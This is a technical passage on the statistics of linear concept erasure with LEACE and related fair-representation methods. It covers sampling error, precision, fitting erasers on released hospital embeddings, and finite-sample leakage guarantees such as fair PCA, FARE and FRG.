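Labelled examples are often scarce when unlabelled ones are plentiful. The covariance Σ of all examples together does not depend on labels, so an analyst can compute δ̂ from 1,000 labelled examples and estimate Σ from a million unlabelled ones. For a balanced concept with an ideal AUROC of 0.95, this reduces the largest stretch from about 2.1 to 1.1. The ideal AUROC after erasure remains 0.84, because δ̂ still comes from only the 1,000 labelled examples.

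Mixing the two sources can also increase leakage. In the six-point example, the population means are (0, 0) and (4, 0), and δ̂ = (4, 2). Suppose the classes are balanced and, within each class, the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The first coordinate then has variance 5 across the whole population, because the gap between the classes adds 4. LEACE uses the reading with the least variance, so with this covariance it relies mainly on the second coordinate. The residual becomes (2.2, −0.9), with length 2.4, compared with 1.8 when the covariance came from the labelled points.

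This does not happen when both estimates come from the same sample, because the gap between the sample's classes lies exactly along δ̂ and cancels out of the map. An ideal linear reader can recover the same information either way. More of the concept may leak to a frozen model, which cannot adapt to the edit, when Σ comes from unlabelled data. The difference is small when τ is small compared with ‖δ‖².

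Unlabelled data can improve δ̂ if a classifier guesses the missing labels, but this requires an extra assumption. Suppose the classes are Gaussian with a known common covariance. For the concept above, a classifier that uses the 1,000 labelled examples to estimate the class means and assigns each new example to the nearer one is right about 82% of the time. With unlimited unlabelled data, the difference between the averages of its two predicted classes is much closer in direction to δ than δ̂ is. Deleting that direction lowers the ideal AUROC after erasure from 0.84 to about 0.66.

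Real representations contain other groupings, and guessed labels can track those instead of the intended concept. A gender classifier that relies on profession would partly sort biographies by profession, so the estimated direction would mix gender with profession. More unlabelled data would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. The resulting eraser is also no longer guaranteed to be exact on the labelled sample, so only a test on separately labelled data can show whether the guesses helped.

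### Fewer dimensions

The sampling error has one component for each dimension, so reducing the number of dimensions before erasure reduces the leak. For example, with 10,000 balanced examples, keeping only the 100 leading principal components (the directions of greatest variance) of a 768-dimensional representation lowers τ from 0.31 to 0.04 and the reference AUROC from 0.65 to 0.56. Reaching an AUROC of 0.56 in all 768 dimensions would take nearly eight times as many labeled examples.

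Keeping only 100 dimensions discards the information in the other 668. Suppose the representation is also used for a task with an ideal AUROC of 0.95, and the information for that task is spread evenly over the whitened dimensions. The reduction would lower the task's AUROC to 0.72. The loss is smaller if the leading components contain most of the task information, but components with greater variance don't necessarily contain more of it.

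A less destructive option is to restrict the estimate and leave the representation alone. The analyst projects δ̂ onto a subspace of k dimensions, in whitened units, and deletes only the resulting direction. Every other direction survives, including those outside the subspace. For a strong concept, the squared residual is about

(k−1)/(n p(1−p)) + ‖δ_out‖²,

where δ_out is the part of δ outside the subspace. The first term is the sampling error within the subspace, and the second is concept information that the eraser never tries to remove.

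With k = 100 and 10,000 balanced examples, restricting the eraser to a subspace beats ordinary LEACE if δ_out accounts for less than about 5% of the squared mean difference of a concept with an ideal AUROC of 0.95. The analyst has to choose the subspace without using the fitting labels, because searching for the directions that best separate the sample's classes would reintroduce the noise. The restricted eraser leaves the part of δ̂ outside the subspace in place, so it is not exact on its fitting sample and can fail the package's test even if it leaks less on new data.

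Deleting more directions from the full representation is much less effective. In whitened units, an analyst can learn only one thing about the residual's direction from the fitting sample, which is that it is perpendicular to δ̂. Using this sample to choose m extra directions to delete therefore removes, on average, only m/(d−1) of the squared residual. Deleting 20 more of the 768 dimensions removes less than 3% of it, and the reference AUROC in the running example stays at 0.65. Finding the residual requires fresh labels, which would help just as much if they were used in a single larger fit.

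### Fitting the eraser on the data to be released

If a hospital plans to publish a fixed set of embeddings and has the concept label for each one, it can fit the eraser on that set. δ̂ is still noisy, but the sample mean difference is now the right thing to remove, because the claim of erasure covers only these records. This largely removes the linear leak caused by estimation error, as the refit of the X-ray erasers showed.

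The fitting sample should contain the released records and no others. If the hospital adds unpublished records to the fit, LEACE equalises the class means of the combined set, but the class means of the published records alone can still differ. The hospital must also keep the labels private, because the class means match exactly and a recipient who knows many of the labels can use that to infer others.

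The guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers. When He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the released RAD-DINO embeddings, a neural attacker's AUROC within the diagnosis groups fell only from 0.771 to 0.740. The guarantee also does not cover next year's patients. The hospital could refit the eraser on old and new records together, but it should not then republish the old records. The two versions would lack slightly different directions, so each would contain what was removed from the other. In exact arithmetic, a linear probe given both versions of a record can recover the whole original embedding, including the concept.

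Fitting a separate eraser on each new batch avoids this problem but needs large batches. If a batch has fewer records than dimensions, LEACE becomes oracle LEACE. EleutherAI warns that oracle LEACE can make the concept easier for a neural network to extract.

He and colleagues found a related failure on real embeddings. They tested an orthogonalisation method that regresses each embedding on the chest-tube label and subtracts the fitted part, the same arithmetic as oracle LEACE. Within the diagnosis groups, the edit raised a neural attacker's AUROC from 0.877 to 0.944 on RAD-DINO embeddings and from 0.803 to 0.946 on BiomedCLIP embeddings. The method subtracts the overall difference between images with and without a tube, which includes the effect of the collapsed lung itself. That is the wrong amount to subtract among patients with the same diagnosis, so the subtraction itself marks the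 images with a tube.

### Computing in double precision

Rounding error needs a separate remedy because it does not depend on the number of labels. After exact erasure, LEACE's reading hᵀr(x) is the same for every record. In practice the values differ slightly, because single-precision numbers carry only about seven significant digits, and these differences can contain a small copy of the original reading. A linear probe with a closed-form solution rescales each direction by its variance, which can magnify this copy millions of times. The concept can therefore remain recoverable even from the fitting sample, as Sharma and Khattar found with single-precision image features.

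Double precision carries about 16 digits and shrinks the copy by a factor of several hundred million. The means, the covariance, the whitening and the edit should all use it. If the recipient needs single-precision files, rounding the finished output is safer than computing the eraser in single precision, because the rounding errors are far larger than the remaining copy and should mask it.

A user of EleutherAI's package can run the fit at low precision without noticing. One README example sets the fitter's number type to match its synthetic data, which are in double precision. Language model activations are often in 16-bit or 32-bit formats, so the same line would run the fit at lower precision unless the user converts them first. The README's test may not reveal the problem, because it uses scikit-learn's logistic regression, which penalises large weights by default, and a probe would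 need enormous weights to exploit such a faint signal. An unpenalised least-squares probe, computed in double precision on the fitting sample, is a stricter check for rounding error.

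## Guarantees that extend to unseen data

More labels reduce the expected leak, but an unlucky fitting sample can still produce an eraser that leaks more than expected. To account for this, a finite-sample guarantee bounds leakage on the population by ε with probability at least 1 − δ₀ over the draw of the fitting sample. Here ε is a level of leakage, such as an AUROC of 0.55, and δ₀ is the maximum chance of exceeding it, such as 5%. If 100 hospitals each fitted an eraser on their own independent sample with δ₀ = 5%, on average at most five of the erasers would leak more than ε.

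The in-sample guarantee is that the linear leak on the fitting sample is always zero. On new data, the leak depends on which examples were in that sample, though in high dimensions this dependence may be weak. *Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates* (2026) reports a test on a hand-contact dataset in which sample size affected the leak far more than the particular examples chosen did. One-direction erasers fitted on repeated subsamples of 200 examples left validation AUROCs between 0.830 and 0.845, while an eraser fitted on all 17,206 examples left an AUROC of 0.639.

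### Fair PCA and PAFO learnability

*Fair Streaming Principal Component Analysis* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2023) proves a guarantee of this form for fair PCA, a method related to mean projection. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces d dimensions to the k leading principal components, and fair PCA does the same while avoiding directions that reveal a protected attribute. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues) shows that an earlier version of fair PCA achieves linear guardedness with suitable settings.

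Lee and colleagues define an unfair subspace, spanned by the difference f between the class means and the m leading eigenvectors of S, where S is the difference between the two classes' second-moment matrices E[xxᵀ]. Earlier methods were designed to make the class covariances match exactly in the kept subspace, which can be impossible, for example when one class varies more than the other in every direction. Deleting m chosen directions is always possible if enough dimensions remain.

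Let the columns of V be k perpendicular unit vectors that span the kept subspace, and let Π_U be the projection onto the unfair subspace. The best fair projection, V*, keeps as much variance as possible subject to Π_U V = 0. A family of distributions is probably approximately fair and optimal (PAFO) learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, returns a V that satisfies two conditions with probability at least 1 − δ₀:

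tr(VᵀΣV) ≥ tr(V*ᵀΣV*) − ε_o

‖Π_U V‖ ≤ ε_f.

The first condition limits the loss of variance compared with V*. The second limits the overlap between the kept and unfair subspaces, which is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they share a direction. Ordinary PCA meets the first condition but can fail the second, while a poor choice of directions outside the unfair subspace does the reverse.

Their algorithm reads the data in blocks. It estimates f with running averages and finds the eigenvectors by repeatedly multiplying a trial matrix by the sample version of S. It then finds V in a similar way, with the estimated unfair subspace removed. It never stores a d × d matrix, so Lee and colleagues could run it on full-resolution CelebA photographs, which have 38,804 pixels per colour channel. A covariance matrix for one channel would have 1.5 billion entries.

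The theorem gives a sufficient number of examples, N₁ + N₂. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number needed to estimate the unfair subspace is

N₁ ≈ (K/p_min) · [ (v/Δ³)(dm/δ₀² + α/η²) + M²/(vΔ) ] + σ²/(p_min g²η²).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p_min | Lower limit on the share of the rarer class |
| Δ | Minimum gap between the m-th and (m+1)-th singular values of S |
| K | Upper limit on the m-th singular value of S |
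| g | Minimum length of the part of f outside the m eigenvectors |
| α | 1 + (upper limit on ‖f‖ divided by g)² |
| σ | Spread of x around its class mean |
| v, M | Limits on the variance and on the largest deviation of xxᵀ |
| η | Required accuracy of the estimated unfair subspace |

If f lies entirely within the span of the m eigenvectors, α is 1 and the last term disappears. The accuracy η must be at least as strict as ε_f. It must also shrink in proportion to ε_o and to δ₀/√(dk), because an error in the unfair subspace also affects which V looks best.

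The formula depends on the dimension d directly and through η, v and σ². When the variance is spread evenly, v and σ² grow in proportion to d, and the sufficient sample size then grows roughly as d², whereas keeping τ fixed requires a sample size proportional to d.

The requirement grows as 1/g² as the mean difference shrinks, because the direction of a short vector is harder to estimate. It is even more sensitive to the eigenvalue gap, since halving Δ multiplies the terms with Δ³ by eight. If the m-th and (m+1)-th singular values are equal, the data do not determine which direction to delete. The second part, N₂, depends in the same way on the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th eigenvalues of the covariance after removal, but not on ε_f or the class balance.

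### From fairness error to residual mean difference

After the projection, the classes differ by Vᵀf. Since f lies in the unfair subspace, Vᵀf = VᵀΠ_U f, and therefore

‖Vᵀf‖ ≤ ε_f ‖f‖.

In units where the within-class covariance is the identity, f is the δ of earlier sections and the squared residual is at most ε_f²‖δ‖². (In other units, a reader can rescale the kept directions, so the limit must be divided by the smallest within-class variance among them.)

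Now suppose that f is perpendicular to the deleted eigenvectors, and consider only the last term of N₁, with η = ε_f. Rearranging it gives

ε_f²‖δ‖² ≈ σ²/(N₁ p_min).

In these units, examples lie about √d from their class mean, so σ² is of order d. The right-hand side is therefore of order d/(N₁ p_min), which equals τ up to constants and logarithmic factors. The theorem's additional requirements come from estimating eigenvectors and from the algorithm.

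The same ε_f allows different amounts of leakage for different concepts. With ε_f = 0.1, an ideal linear reader could reach an AUROC of 0.57 if the concept's AUROC was 0.95 before erasure, and 0.62 if it was 0.999. Keeping the AUROC below 0.55 for the concept that started at 0.95 requires an ε_f below about 0.076.

Even if ε_f were zero, a quadratic probe could still use the rest of S. Deleting more eigenvectors reduces this leak but can also remove useful information. On Adult, a census dataset used to predict income, Lee and colleagues reduced 102 features to two. Deleting only the mean difference lowered the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions from 0.19 to 0.07, and accuracy from 82.4% to 80.6%. Deleting 15 eigenvectors as well brought the gap to zero but lowered accuracy to 75.5%, about the same as always predicting the lower income.

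The theorem describes how the required sample size grows, but it cannot certify a particular eraser because it omits its constants and depends on unknown population quantities.

### Certificates for every predictor

Research on fair representations offers bounds that an analyst can calculate. They limit the demographic parity gap,

|P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0)|,

for every yes-or-no prediction Ŷ that anyone could make from the representation, whether linear or not. If this gap is at most T for every predictor, no score can have an AUROC above 1 − (1−T)²/2. For comparison, an ideal linear reader with an AUROC of 0.65 on Gaussian classes can produce a gap of about 0.22.

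*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) obtains such a bound by restricting the encoder to a finite number of outputs. A decision tree sorts people into cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same representation. One cell in the census experiments contains people over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree who work in management, business or science. The tree's splitting rule favours cells that predict the task but mix both groups.

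With so few possible outputs, the best attack is simply to guess, in each cell, the group that is more likely to produce it. To bound its success, Jovanović and colleagues count the members of each group in each cell on a validation sample not used to build the tree. They calculate an exact binomial confidence interval for every cell, then use a third sample to bound the average over cells. The bound uses the training data only for the overall group shares. The resulting certificate holds with 95% confidence for independent examples from any distribution.

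This method would not work on ordinary embeddings, because two people almost never have the same 768 numbers. Each cell would contain one person, so its group shares would be unknown.

In one example on the Health dataset, with age as the protected attribute, a classifier had a measured gap of 26.2% and the certificate was 39.1%. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half of them to maximize the gap, and all 24 gaps were below the certificate. However, a gap of 39.1% still allows an AUROC of up to 0.81.

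*Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023) presents FRG, a method that does not restrict the encoder's form. The user chooses ε and δ₀. FRG trains a candidate encoder on one part of the data and tests it on the rest by calculating an upper confidence bound on the mutual information between the representation and the attribute. This bound implies a bound on the gap. If the bound is too high, FRG returns "No Solution Found". It does not test another candidate on the same data, because repeated attempts would invalidate the stated probability.

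On Adult, with ε = 0.2 and δ₀ = 0.1, FRG exceeded the limit in fewer than 10% of runs and always returned an encoder. But the test required mutual information below about 0.0044, which pushed the measured gap close to zero and made the representation much less useful. For a target of 0.08, Luo and colleagues used a practical threshold of 0.32 instead. The gaps usually stayed within the target, but the guarantee no longer applied.

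### Extensions from 2025

In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace the mutual-information bound with an adversary. They prove that the gap equals |Cov(Ŷ, Z)|/Var(Z), so the worst case is the prediction that covaries most with the attribute. They train an adversary to find this prediction, then use separate data to calculate a confidence limit for its gap.

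With δ₀ = 0.1 and targets from 0.04 to 0.16 on Adult, the new version kept violations to at most 10% of runs. Each setting had 20 runs, and even zero violations in 20 would be compatible with a true rate of 14%. The guarantee also assumes an optimal adversary. A real adversary, like a probe, may miss information, and the limit then applies only to the attack it found.

Two other papers offer bounds that are harder to apply. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) penalises dependence between the representation and the attribute. Its theorem bounds the remaining dependence by estimation error plus the dependence left by an oracle that achieves the best trade-off between prediction and fairness in the population. More data reduces the estimation error, but the oracle's dependence need not be zero.

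*Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) concerns image generators and sketches a proof that a discriminator's measured error is close to the optimal error. The difference is at most a constant times

√((VC + log(1/δ₀))/n),

where VC measures the flexibility of the discriminator class. For linear discriminators in 768 dimensions, VC is 769, so with 10,000 examples the square root is 0.28 even before the unstated constant. An error of 0.5, which is chance, would therefore not rule out a much better discriminator.

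### A bound for LEACE

There appears to be no published finite-sample guarantee for LEACE itself. The theorems in *LEACE* do not involve a sample size, and He and colleagues estimate the typical leak but not the probability of a larger one. For Gaussian classes with the same covariance, however, a bound follows from the identity behind the residual.

Any linear score of the erased data equals, up to an additive constant, a score bᵀx of the original data with bᵀδ̂ = 0. Since δ̂ = δ + ξ, the class means of this score differ by bᵀδ = −bᵀξ. In coordinates where the within-class covariance is the identity, the means are therefore at most ‖ξ‖ standard deviations apart. This bound holds however strong the concept is and however poor the covariance estimate is.

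For independent examples, n p(1−p)‖ξ‖² follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, where p is the share of positives in the fitting sample. If q is the value that this distribution exceeds with probability δ₀, then with probability 1 − δ₀ every linear reader's AUROC is at most

Φ(√(q / (2n p(1−p)))).

The table gives this bound for 768 dimensions, balanced classes and δ₀ = 5%. The last column replaces the chi-squared distribution with Markov's inequality, which uses only the expected value of ‖ξ‖². The conversion to AUROC still assumes normally distributed scores.

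| Fitting sample | Reference AUROC | 95% bound, Gaussian classes | 95% bound, Markov |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| 100,000 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

The Gaussian bound is close to the reference value because the length of a random vector in 768 dimensions varies little. Lowering δ₀ from 5% to 0.1% raises the bound for 10,000 examples only from 0.659 to 0.664. But the sample size that suffices in the fair PCA theorem grows as 1/δ₀², partly because the theorem's algorithm starts from a random matrix that may point almost entirely in the wrong direction.

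A separate labelled sample can give a tighter bound for a weak concept. Hotelling's T², the multivariate version of the t-test, measures the difference between class means in all directions at once, so under the same Gaussian assumptions its upper confidence limit applies to every linear reader. For a concept with an ideal AUROC of 0.60 and an eraser fitted on 1,000 examples, the bound available in advance is 0.90. With 10,000 balanced held-out examples, the upper limit from T² would typically be about 0.61, close to the true value.

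### Are the bounds too loose to use?

Several of the reported bounds are loose. When Jovanović and colleagues reused representations for new tasks and kept the measured gap at or below 0.20, the certificates ranged from 0.48 to 0.73. Luo and colleagues found in 2025 that FARE's certificates were often several times larger than the desired limit. A loose bound can make the representation worse, because a developer who must meet a target has to remove more information than the target requires.

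Showing that a probe performs at chance avoids this drawback but supports a much weaker claim. That result covers one attacker trained on one sample, while a certificate bounds how much leakage can remain and how often the procedure can be wrong. In the 2025 experiments, several competing methods met the fairness limit on validation data but often exceeded it on test data.

The LEACE calculation also shows that a finite-sample bound for linear readers can be tight when its Gaussian assumptions are realistic and the examples are independent. If 10,000 photographs provide only as much information as 1,000 independent ones, the correct bound is 0.90 instead of 0.66. FARE's guarantee is much broader, since it covers every nonlinear reader without assumptions about the distribution, but it requires giving up most of the detail in the representation.
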